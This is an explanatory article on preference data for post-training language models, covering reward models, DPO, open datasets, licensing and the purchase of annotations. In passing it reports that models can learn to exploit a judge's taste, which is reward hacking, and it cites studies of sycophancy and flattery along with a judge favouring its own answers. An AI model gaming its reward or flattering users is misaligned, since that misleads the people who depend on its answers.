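# Preference Data for Post-Training Language Models: What Is Openly Available and How It Is Designed

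## What is preference data, and how does training use it?

Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt someone judged better. Developers use it in post-training, which is all the training after a language model has learned to predict text. Before post-training, a model only continues documents. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training trains it to answer in ways people find useful and acceptable.

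Much of current practice goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 annotators (people who write prompts or judge answers for a dataset) to write example answers and rank answers written by models. They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on both. Annotators preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

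### The stages of post-training

Most recipes combine three kinds of training, and each needs different data. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, uses instruction data, which pairs each prompt with one good answer for the model to imitate. Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The third kind, which *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no example answers. The model writes its own answers, and an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct or the code passes a test, determines which ones earn a reward.

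Suppose the prompt is "A courier left my neighbour's parcel with me. Write a short note to put under their door." As instruction data, the record contains that prompt and one answer to imitate, "Hi, I'm in flat 12 and I have a parcel of yours. Knock any time after six." As a preference pair, the record keeps the prompt, marks that answer as chosen, and adds a rejected one: "Dear neighbour, I hope you are well. I am writing to let you know that a parcel has arrived. Kind regards." The rejected note is polite, grammatical and accurate, but it doesn't say where the parcel is. Instruction data can't show that contrast because it contains only the good note.

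Instruction tuning usually comes first, followed by preference training and then training with verifiable rewards. The Allen Institute for AI followed this order for Tülu 3 and later for Olmo 3. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a named dataset for every stage. *WildTrace* (2026) still lists the same three methods as typical of modern recipes.

Scores from the largest Tülu 3 model give some idea of what each stage contributes. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers, the Tülu model's win rate rose from 30.4% after instruction tuning to 49.8% after preference training, and training with verifiable rewards added less than two points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, preference training lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9, and verifiable rewards then raised it to 67.3.

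The order isn't fixed, though. In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on mathematics and code straight after instruction tuning and left preference training until last. They did this because they considered the preference reward less reliable. A model can learn to exploit a judge's taste more easily than it can fake a passing test, and they wanted to give it as little time as possible to exploit the judge. The preference stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

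### Why developers collect comparisons

A person would struggle to demonstrate a backflip for a simulated robot with unfamiliar joints, but could easily tell which of two clips looks more like one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) bases its training method on such comparisons. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and contractors took an average of three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the robot a backflip, for which nobody had a scoring formula. In some domains, people also found it easier to compare two clips than to give a single clip a numerical score.

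Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments of text are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that AI models supervising data collection can likewise tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one.

The other reason is that many requests, such as one for a short story about a bear at the beach, have no right answer to demonstrate. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, and classification and question answering only about 18%. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that developers turn to preferences when correctness can't settle a question, such as which poem is better,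 which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

The label "chosen" means only that an answer was preferred to the alternative shown with it. Both answers may be wrong, or both right, but as Lambert notes, a model can still learn from the pair if the label is sound.

### How annotators record a judgment

A rating scores one answer on its own, say 4 out of 5. A ranking orders several answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine answers at a time, because a ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs: 6 pairs from four answers, 36 from nine. (Those 36 aren't 36 independent opinions. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pile, the model they trained on them overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all pairs from one prompt together.)

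Graded scales also record how much better one answer is. A five-point scale might run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the annotator has to lean one way. A thumbs up or down carries the least information, a single bit about a single answer. Products can collect these ratings from users during normal use, but the ratings don't compare answers, and training on them directly requires an algorithm designed for labels on single answers.

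Most of this detail never reaches the model. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only as chosen and rejected and stores the ratings separately, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. Ratings can also be turned into pairs. The builders of the UltraFeedback dataset paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a random lower-rated one. Christiano and colleagues recorded ties as half a vote for each side and threw out the pairs that people said they couldn't compare.

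### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair records a single comparison in which response A beat response B. To train on thousands of these comparisons, developers need a model of how the outcomes arise, and nearly all developers use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

Give every answer a score $r$, which can be any number, positive or negative. Turn the score into a positive strength, $e^{r}$. Now assume that A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

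$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Only the difference between the scores matters. Add 10 to both and the probability stays where it was, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to pin their scale down by hand, shifting it so that the annotators' own example answers averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues compare the arrangement to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

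A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give any answer such a score. Developers usually make one from a language model, replacing its last layer so that it puts out a single number instead of a next word. They then adjust it to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

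with the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives the note with the flat number 1.2 and the vague one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model puts the probability that an annotator prefers the first note at $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the annotator preferred the vague note, the loss is $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past.

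Human labels are noisy, so a reward model should predict a probability rather than a definite choice. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some annotators' labels predicted the other annotators' choices with 69.6% accuracy. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for disagreement when two responses are close in quality, but it treats a mistake on an easy pair as nearly impossible. People do make such mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

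The assumption that a single score per answer is enough is harder to fix. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. Lambert argues that real preferences do form such cycles when the choice is complex. He also argues that they change over time, depend on how the question is framed, and combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into one judgement. A reward model reduces all of this to a single score, and training then strongly optimises the language model for that score.

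### From scores to a better model

The original way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the language model from the end of instruction tuning. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing kinds of answers that were absent from the reward model's training data, for which the scores are unreliable.

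This works, but it means training and running several large models at once. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their starting point is a known result: for any reward, the best model under the drift penalty has an exact form. Take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

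$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can afford to compute it, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores. It cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

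$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where } h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (for "lose"). The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the frozen reference model gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The log-ratio $h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is zero if training has not changed the answer's probability and positive if training has made the answer more likely.

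Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen note and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen note is then about seven times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected note about a twentieth as likely. The formula gives $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, which corresponds to a probability of $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ and a loss of about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. When $\beta$ is small, even a large shift in the model raises the probability only modestly. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a probability of 0.92.

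Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, most strongly on pairs the model currently gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give 0.62, even though both notes have become less likely than they were at the start.

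### Four choices behind every dataset

With both losses, the pairs alone define what makes an answer good. Whoever builds a set of pairs must decide where the prompts come from, which models write the answers, who judges them, and what instructions the judges follow.

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models in OpenAI's web interface, with at most 200 from any one user. Annotators wrote the first prompts, before there were any such customers.

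Most of the answers came from their own instruction-tuned models. That made the comparisons on-policy data, meaning pairs whose answers come from the model in training or a close relative. Lambert describes this sense of the term, which is the common one for preference data. The term is stricter in reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for answers freshly sampled from the current model, and by that standard DPO on a fixed file of pairs is usually off-policy. Whether data is on-policy matters to anyone who downloads a dataset, because most of the answers in it will come from somebody else's models.

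In AI feedback, a language model supplies the preference labels instead of a person. A language model that compares or scores answers, whether to build data or to evaluate other models, is called a judge model. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't have to be trained on preference pairs; prompting it to pick the better answer may be enough. Its scores can also serve directly as the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judge models scored each answer from 0 to 9 while another model trained on the scores, and running the judges took as many machines as the training did. Some datasets are labeled without a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in Olmo 3's preference data that were labeled by model size, with a 32-billion-parameter model writing every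 chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writing every rejected one.

When good qualities conflict, which response counts as "better" depends on the instructions annotators receive. InstructGPT's annotators had detailed written guidance. For training data, they were told to put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might lead to harm. For the final evaluation, the researchers told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. Annotators could therefore prefer a frank answer to a dangerous question when labeling training data but reject the same answer in the final evaluation.

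## Which preference and instruction datasets can anyone download?

A downloaded dataset comes with those four choices already made. The easiest to check is who did the judging, which largely determines how much the data cost to make and what a company may do with it. In the open datasets, the judges are either people (paid annotators, volunteers or website visitors) or language models.

### Sets that people judged

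Anthropic released HH-RLHF (the HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") in April 2022, and it is the oldest general-purpose set still in wide use. Paid crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies, judging helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in the other. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the size as 161,000 comparisons for training and 8,550 for testing. Anthropic gathered the helpfulness part in three rounds, first using replies from its base assistant models, then replies selected by a model trained on preferences, and finally replies collected while training was under way. These replies came from Anthropic's own models as they improved, so four years later the data is off-policy for any model being trained now.

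*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the third dataset in Nvidia's HelpSteer series, which still relies on paid human annotators. The dataset has 40,476 comparisons, up from 9,125 in its predecessor. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale with no midpoint, and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. Specialists handled the science, programming and non-English parts. For each pair, the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed best, and they dropped the pair from the release if even those three were far apart.

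MultiPref has 10,461 pairs built on 5,323 prompts, and it includes the separate verdicts of four annotators on every pair. When *ResponseRank* (2025) used it, about 26% of those verdicts were ties. Anyone who wants to study disagreement among annotators needs separate verdicts like these, because a majority label hides it.

Volunteers wrote and rated the conversations in OpenAssistant (2023). The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, but *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) counts only 17,966 comparison pairs in OpenAssistant's first release.

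The comparisons in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) come from Reddit votes rather than annotators. There are 385,800 of them, according to *Pref-CTRL* (2026). Each record has a post that asks a question and two comments that answer it. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other and still has a higher score. The timing matters because an earlier comment has longer to collect votes, so its higher score might only reflect the extra time. The posts come from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice.

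Arena Human Preference 140K also comes from votes. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website ask two unnamed models a question and pick the answer they prefer. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) describes the release as conversations reconstructed from votes cast in 2025. The French government runs a similar site for French speakers, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes its data. The government publishes three separate datasets from the site, which contain the conversations, the votes on whole conversations and the reactions to single messages.

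These older sets pool people's judgments, or at most show that individuals disagreed. PRISM (2024), Community Alignment and OpenAI's Collective Alignment 1 survey values across populations to show who prefers what. Researchers have started to use them alongside the older sets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, drew 10,964 examples from Community Alignment, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 18,064 from HH-RLHF. PRISM is smaller, and Suh and Chang left it out of their study because they could not get 50,000 conversations from it.

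### Sets that language models judged

UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from late 2023, use GPT-4 as the judge. Nectar gives several ranked answers per prompt, whereas UltraFeedback gives scores.

The largest open sets of AI-feedback preference pairs with fully published recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues built 354,192 pairs, from which they drew a mixture of 271,409 for their smallest model and another of 334,302 for the next size up. GPT-4o rated the answers, which came from a pool of 22 models according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). Olmo 3 has two preference sets under the name Dolci. In the set for its ordinary chat models, a GPT model judged about half of the 259,922 pairs, and the size of the answering model determined the preferred answer in nearly all the others. In the set for its reasoning models, model size determined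 the preferred answer in all 200,000 pairs.

The table lists the main preference datasets. The unit of size changes from row to row because the makers count different things.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Prompts from | Judge | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 170,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | Paid crowdworkers | English | MIT |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 comparisons | ShareGPT | Paid annotators | English | CC-BY-4.0 |
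| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | WildChat, ShareGPT | Paid annotators, some specialists | English and 13 others | CC-BY-4.0 |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | 161,443 messages | Volunteers | Volunteers | 35 | Apache 2.0 |
| Stanford SHP | 2022 | 385,800 comparisons | Reddit posts | Reddit votes | English | See dataset card |
| Arena Human Preference 140K | 2025 | About 140,000 votes | Site visitors | Site visitors | Mixed | See dataset card |
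| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | Six public datasets | GPT-4 | English | MIT; OpenAI's terms may apply |
| Nectar | 2023 | Several ranked answers per prompt | Public datasets | GPT-4 | English | OpenAI's terms may apply |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 2024 | 354,192 pairs | Public datasets, chat logs, synthetic prompts | GPT-4o | English and others | Permissive; OpenAI's terms may apply |
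| Dolci Instruct DPO (Olmo 3) | 2025 | 259,922 pairs | As for Tülu 3 | GPT model for half, model size for most of the rest | English and others | See dataset card; OpenAI's terms may apply |
| Dolci Think DPO (Olmo 3) | 2025 | 200,000 pairs | As for Tülu 3 | Model size | English and others | See dataset card |

### How Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback

Many later datasets copy UltraFeedback's method, its prompts or both. Cui and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of human feedback, which they believed had left open-source developers with datasets that were either small or limited to one task, such as summarising.

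UltraFeedback's prompts came from six public datasets. The initial set included every training question from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, which test whether a model repeats common errors or accepts a false premise. It also included 10,000 prompts each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, mostly written by language models, and 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The rest came from FLAN, a large compilation of older language-processing tasks, which supplied 3,000 prompts that call for step-by-step reasoning and ten prompts for each of its other tasks. After a check for overlap with test sets, the dataset had 63,967 prompts.

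For each prompt, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which gave them 255,864 answers in total. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard down to Pythia-12B and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. It deliberately included several sizes of the same model family so that a reward model couldn't learn to treat a family's style as a sign of quality. The Llama 2 chat models, for example, probably write in much the same style at 7 billion parameters as at 70 billion, so that style would appear in both weak and strong answers. The researchers also added a short principle to each model's instructions, such as one about honesty, to vary its behaviour further.

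GPT-4 then received each prompt with its four answers and scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities: following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The request described what each score meant, and GPT-4 had to give a reason for each score. Showing all four answers at once was meant to keep the scoring consistent. In separate requests, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and gave it one overall score.

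The last step averages each answer's four scores and compares the answers in pairs. If the four answers to a prompt average 4.5, 4, 4 and 2.5, five of the six possible pairs have a winner and one is a tie. Six pairs for each of the 63,967 prompts would make 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues report 340,025, so probably about one pair in nine was a tie.

Most people train on a smaller "binarized" version, which has one pair of answers per prompt and records both scores, according to *iREPO* (2024). In the example, the answer scored 4.5 would be chosen, and the rejected one might be the slightly worse answer scored 4 or the much worse one scored 2.5, a difference that standard DPO doesn't use.

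Cui and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4's scores substitute for human judgment. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four sets of human comparisons, where it picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time on average. Adding three open sets of human comparisons to the training data raised that to 71.0%. But those three sets came from the same sources as three of the four tests, so some of the gain may come from training on data similar to the tests. On the fourth test, a set of web-research answers that neither model had trained on, accuracy was 65.1% without the human data and 65.2% with it.

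Wang and colleagues are less impressed, arguing that a dataset can't be better than its judge and that GPT-4 picks the better answer only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The best reward models trained on human labels score well above that. But Wang and colleagues also call RewardBench outdated and say that flaws in it distort the results, so the score is weak evidence. Their other objection seems stronger to me, which is that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and was one of the 17 models whose answers it graded.

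### Instruction sets and chat logs

Instruction data needs no comparisons, so the open sets are larger. Tülu 3's instruction mixture has 939,344 prompts. Lambert and colleagues took about 70% of them from existing collections, including No Robots, for which skilled annotators wrote about 9,500 examples. They generated the other 285,000 or so. They gave GPT-4o a different persona for each maths problem, such as a machine-learning researcher who works on neural networks, to keep it from repeating the same problem. The personas came from a set of about 250,000. GPT-4o also wrote the maths solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

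Olmo 3's instruction set for chat models has 2,152,112 prompts, and the one for its smaller reasoning model has 2,268,468. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models and datasets, publishes SmolTalk, a dataset it made for its own small models. Nvidia releases post-training data for its Nemotron models, and Ettinger and colleagues took 113,777 coding prompts from it for Olmo 3.

Raw chat logs contain no judgments, and nobody has checked the model answers in them. They are useful for their prompts, which are requests from real users. Ai2 collected the first million WildChat conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats, according to its *Open technologies* page. WildChat-4.8M includes that first million and adds conversations with newer models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from visitors to Chatbot Arena and to a demo of Vicuna, an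 early open chatbot.

Free access to a chatbot attracts a particular kind of user. Suh and Chang cite earlier work that found WildChat-4.8M's users more engaged than users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Builders of preference data still use the WildChat logs because few other open sources show what people ask when no researcher has given them a task.

### How much the datasets overlap

The same FLAN question could have entered UltraFeedback in 2023, Tülu 3 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in 2025. Each dataset would have paired it with new answers and a new judgment of which was better. The table shows how many prompts in four later datasets trace back to UltraFeedback or WildChat.

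| Later set | Total | From UltraFeedback | From WildChat | Share from the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 preference data | 354,192 | 41,635 | 110,782 | 43% |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | 259,922 | 22,303 | 30,248 | 20% |
| Dolci Think DPO | 200,000 | 32,778 | 40,701 | 37% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | None listed | 23,556 | 58% |

These shares understate the overlap because Dolci Instruct DPO also contains more than 26,000 maths and coding prompts that Lambert and colleagues wrote for Tülu 3, as well as FLAN prompts that didn't pass through UltraFeedback.

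Other datasets reuse existing pairs. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, both from late 2024, combine selections from earlier sets, including HelpSteer2. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five popular sets, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 preference data, and drew on all five to make a new one, UltraMix. UltraMix adds no new requests, but it is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 set and beat it on key benchmarks, so a good selection of existing pairs can be worth publishing.

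Repackaging inflates the count further. One list of eleven preference datasets on Hugging Face includes four versions of UltraFeedback, one of which is an Italian translation. These four versions have about 435,000 rows in total, all derived from the same set of about 64,000 prompts. Another version, with 63,100 rows, is in Hugging Face's *Preference datasets*, a collection of older datasets in a common format for the company's training library.

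Making more pairs from the same answers doesn't seem to help. Lambert and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback, going from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000. The model trained on the largest version did about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest, and slightly worse on some tests. Adding pairs with new prompts did improve results.

Instruction datasets can also contain far fewer distinct prompts than examples. Olmo 3's reasoning set lists 752,997 maths examples from one source, but that source repeats each problem 16 times with different worked solutions, so it has only about 47,000 different problems.

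Paying crowdworkers, running a voting site and offering free chatbot access evidently produce different kinds of conversation, even on the same subjects. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to predict which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. It was most accurate on HH-RLHF and least accurate on WildChat-4.8M, which it often mislabelled as the smaller WildChat. When the classifier had to distinguish between only two datasets, matching them by topic, type of request and length lowered its accuracy by only three to six percentage points.

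### What people still use in 2026

Research papers from 2026 still rely on HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant, SHP, Nectar and UltraFeedback, mainly because a new training method is easier to assess on a dataset that earlier methods also used. *Pref-CTRL*, for instance, tests on 1,000 examples each from HH-RLHF and SHP. But Wang and colleagues consider HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant low in quality by 2025 standards, partly because the answers in HH-RLHF came from a few relatively weak models.

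Teams that build models have largely stopped using the older datasets. Neither of Olmo 3's preference sets lists HH-RLHF, SHP or Nectar as a source, and one of them, Dolci Instruct DPO, takes only 493 prompts from OpenAssistant. HelpSteer3-Preference is still used. Its Hugging Face page lists 16 models that cite it, including an Nvidia reward model whose name ends in 2603, apparently for March 2026.

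Some of the new data in 2026 is built from older datasets. *BA-DPO* (2026) introduces Signed-UltraFeedback, 7,177 UltraFeedback pairs with invented signatures under the answers and new labels from simulated annotators, some of them biased. The dataset is well suited to testing whether a training method can correct for biased judges, but it adds no new requests. The French arena adds new requests in a language that most open preference datasets leave out.

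### Three meanings of "open"

People call a dataset open if anyone can download it, if its licence allows commercial training, or if its makers published the annotators' instructions. A dataset that is open in one of these ways may not be open in the others.

Among the licences in the table, MIT, Apache 2.0 and CC-BY-4.0 allow commercial use if the user keeps the required notices or gives credit. WildChat-1M uses the ODC-BY licence. Ai2, which also adopted ODC-BY for the pretraining dataset Dolma, explains that users may modify the data and build on it if they credit the source. They don't have to put their own version under the same licence.

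Text written by a company's model raises a harder licensing problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* lists the dataset's licence as MIT, but Cui and colleagues could only grant rights they held. OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Wang and colleagues therefore rate UltraFeedback and Nectar as only partly suitable for commercial use. An MIT licence can't settle whether OpenAI's terms bind someone who only downloads the labels. The same doubt applies to Tülu 3's labels and about half of those in Dolci Instruct DPO.

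All three French datasets have the French state's standard open licence, Etalab 2.0, but with an explicit restriction on answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones. Users may analyse those answers or use them for evaluation, but may not train models on them.

To avoid such limits, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used answers from 17 models that permit commercial use, two of which required a contract with the French company Mistral. Many of their prompts were the latest message in a longer conversation with ChatGPT, so they replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with new ones from their own pool of models. This solves the licensing problem but makes the conversations less realistic, since a user's follow-up may now refer to something that the new reply doesn't contain.

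Preference labels can be hard to interpret without the instructions behind them. HelpSteer3-Preference comes with its guidelines, which instructed annotators to mark down answers in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments. This can explain why one correct program lost to another. For datasets with AI feedback, the judge's prompt is the complete set of instructions, and both Cui and colleagues and Lambert and colleagues published theirs. Reddit's voters had no common instructions, so an upvote may mean that a comment was correct, funny or kind.

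HelpSteer3-Preference is open in all three ways, but some developers would still refuse it because it includes prompts from ShareGPT. Wang and colleagues treat ShareGPT as free for any use under a CC0 licence. Lambert and colleagues consider its legal origin questionable, because the people who shared those conversations never agreed to their release as a dataset or use in training. For this reason, they removed the ShareGPT prompts from UltraFeedback and rejected HelpSteer2 altogether. By the same rule, they would have to drop 16,920 of HelpSteer3-Preference's 40,476 comparisons.

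## Why is most human preference data never published?

HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the larger recent public sets of paid human comparisons, has 40,476 pairs. By early 2022, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for 33,207 prompts. Each prompt had four to nine answers, which gives at least 199,000 pairs and possibly over a million. OpenAI never released them. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the data was collected.

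### What a contract buys

Developers usually buy human comparisons from data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage the annotators. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on post-training, puts a typical smaller contract at about $500,000. The vendor delivers weekly batches for perhaps six weeks. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks working out what they want, and the buyer discards much of the early data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

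Preference data that a company buys may not improve its models. Lambert was at Hugging Face when it first bought preference data, over a period of six weeks. In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, he recalls that the team wasn't ready to use the data and saw no meaningful gains on its evaluations. In the last weeks, it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. The team couldn't easily wait for a better model, because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. Vendors also favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and some delivered only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

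This account comes from one practitioner, writing mostly as a small buyer. The largest buyers spend far more. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google paid Scale AI about $150 million in 2024 and had planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. Reuters also reports that a single annotation could cost as much as $100. At that price, a $500,000 contract would buy 5,000 annotations. Ordinary comparisons presumably cost much less, and Google's total also covers other human-labeled data, so neither source gives the price of a preference pair.

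Experts now also work on other products, such as training environments, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for completing them. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year.

According to Lambert, vendors' default contract terms often forbid buyers to release preference data, and the clause may be in the fine print. High prices explain why few organisations have the data, but not why buyers don't share it, since putting it online costs almost nothing once they have paid for it.

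### How Hugging Face commissioned No Robots

The best-documented purchase is of instruction data rather than preference pairs. In 2023, Hugging Face wanted human-written examples for researchers to compare with the machine-written ones then in wide use. The team began with the vendors named in papers on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models. After choosing a vendor, it specified the mix of tasks and ruled out any text from a language model. The vendor found the annotators.

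The mix of tasks in No Robots closely follows InstructGPT's. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* lists 10,000 examples, including 4,560 writing tasks, 1,240 open questions and 1,120 requests for ideas. The same categories made up 45.6%, 12.4% and 11.2% of the customer prompts OpenAI had sorted. Hugging Face couldn't get OpenAI's data, but it could order new data in the same proportions because OpenAI had published the percentages.

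In *non-commercial license*, a discussion on the dataset's page, users asked why they couldn't use the data commercially. A member of the team replied that Hugging Face would have liked a permissive licence too, but the vendor had made the restriction a condition of any public release. The vendor had also asked for anonymity. The dataset card says only "More Information Needed" under its headings for the annotation process and the annotators.

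One user had come to report numerous errors in the dataset. On seeing the licence, the user decided to throw the data away instead.

The exchange supports Lambert's point about contract terms, but it isn't independent evidence, because Lambert was on the No Robots team. The vendor probably wanted to protect its sales. Hugging Face told users they could buy similar datasets from the same kinds of vendor, and a free version for companies would have competed with that business.

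### What annotator instructions decide

A buyer and a vendor also agree on instructions for the annotators, which can run to many pages and normally stay private. OpenAI published the full instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy and put it on the textbook's website, and a long excerpt is still in the appendix of the InstructGPT paper.

The excerpt comes from the final evaluation, in which annotators usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. An answer could still win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

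Another passage covers questions with a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, an answer that calls the matter unclear counts as misleading, because a truthful answer has to correct the premise. The instructions also limit invention. A model drafting a reply to a real email shouldn't claim that the sender is free next weekend, but a model asked for an email to Socrates may make up any details.

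Other developers may settle such questions differently or leave them to the annotator. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) draws partly on OpenAI's document but defines the helpful answer as the one "you personally find more useful".

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back. One answer includes a clear letter ready to send but gets a deadline slightly wrong. The other gives the right deadline and little else. OpenAI's rules for the final evaluation favor the second answer because this is legal advice. Lambert's rules favor the first if the annotator would rather have the letter. Both datasets would record one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, but not the different criteria behind those choices.

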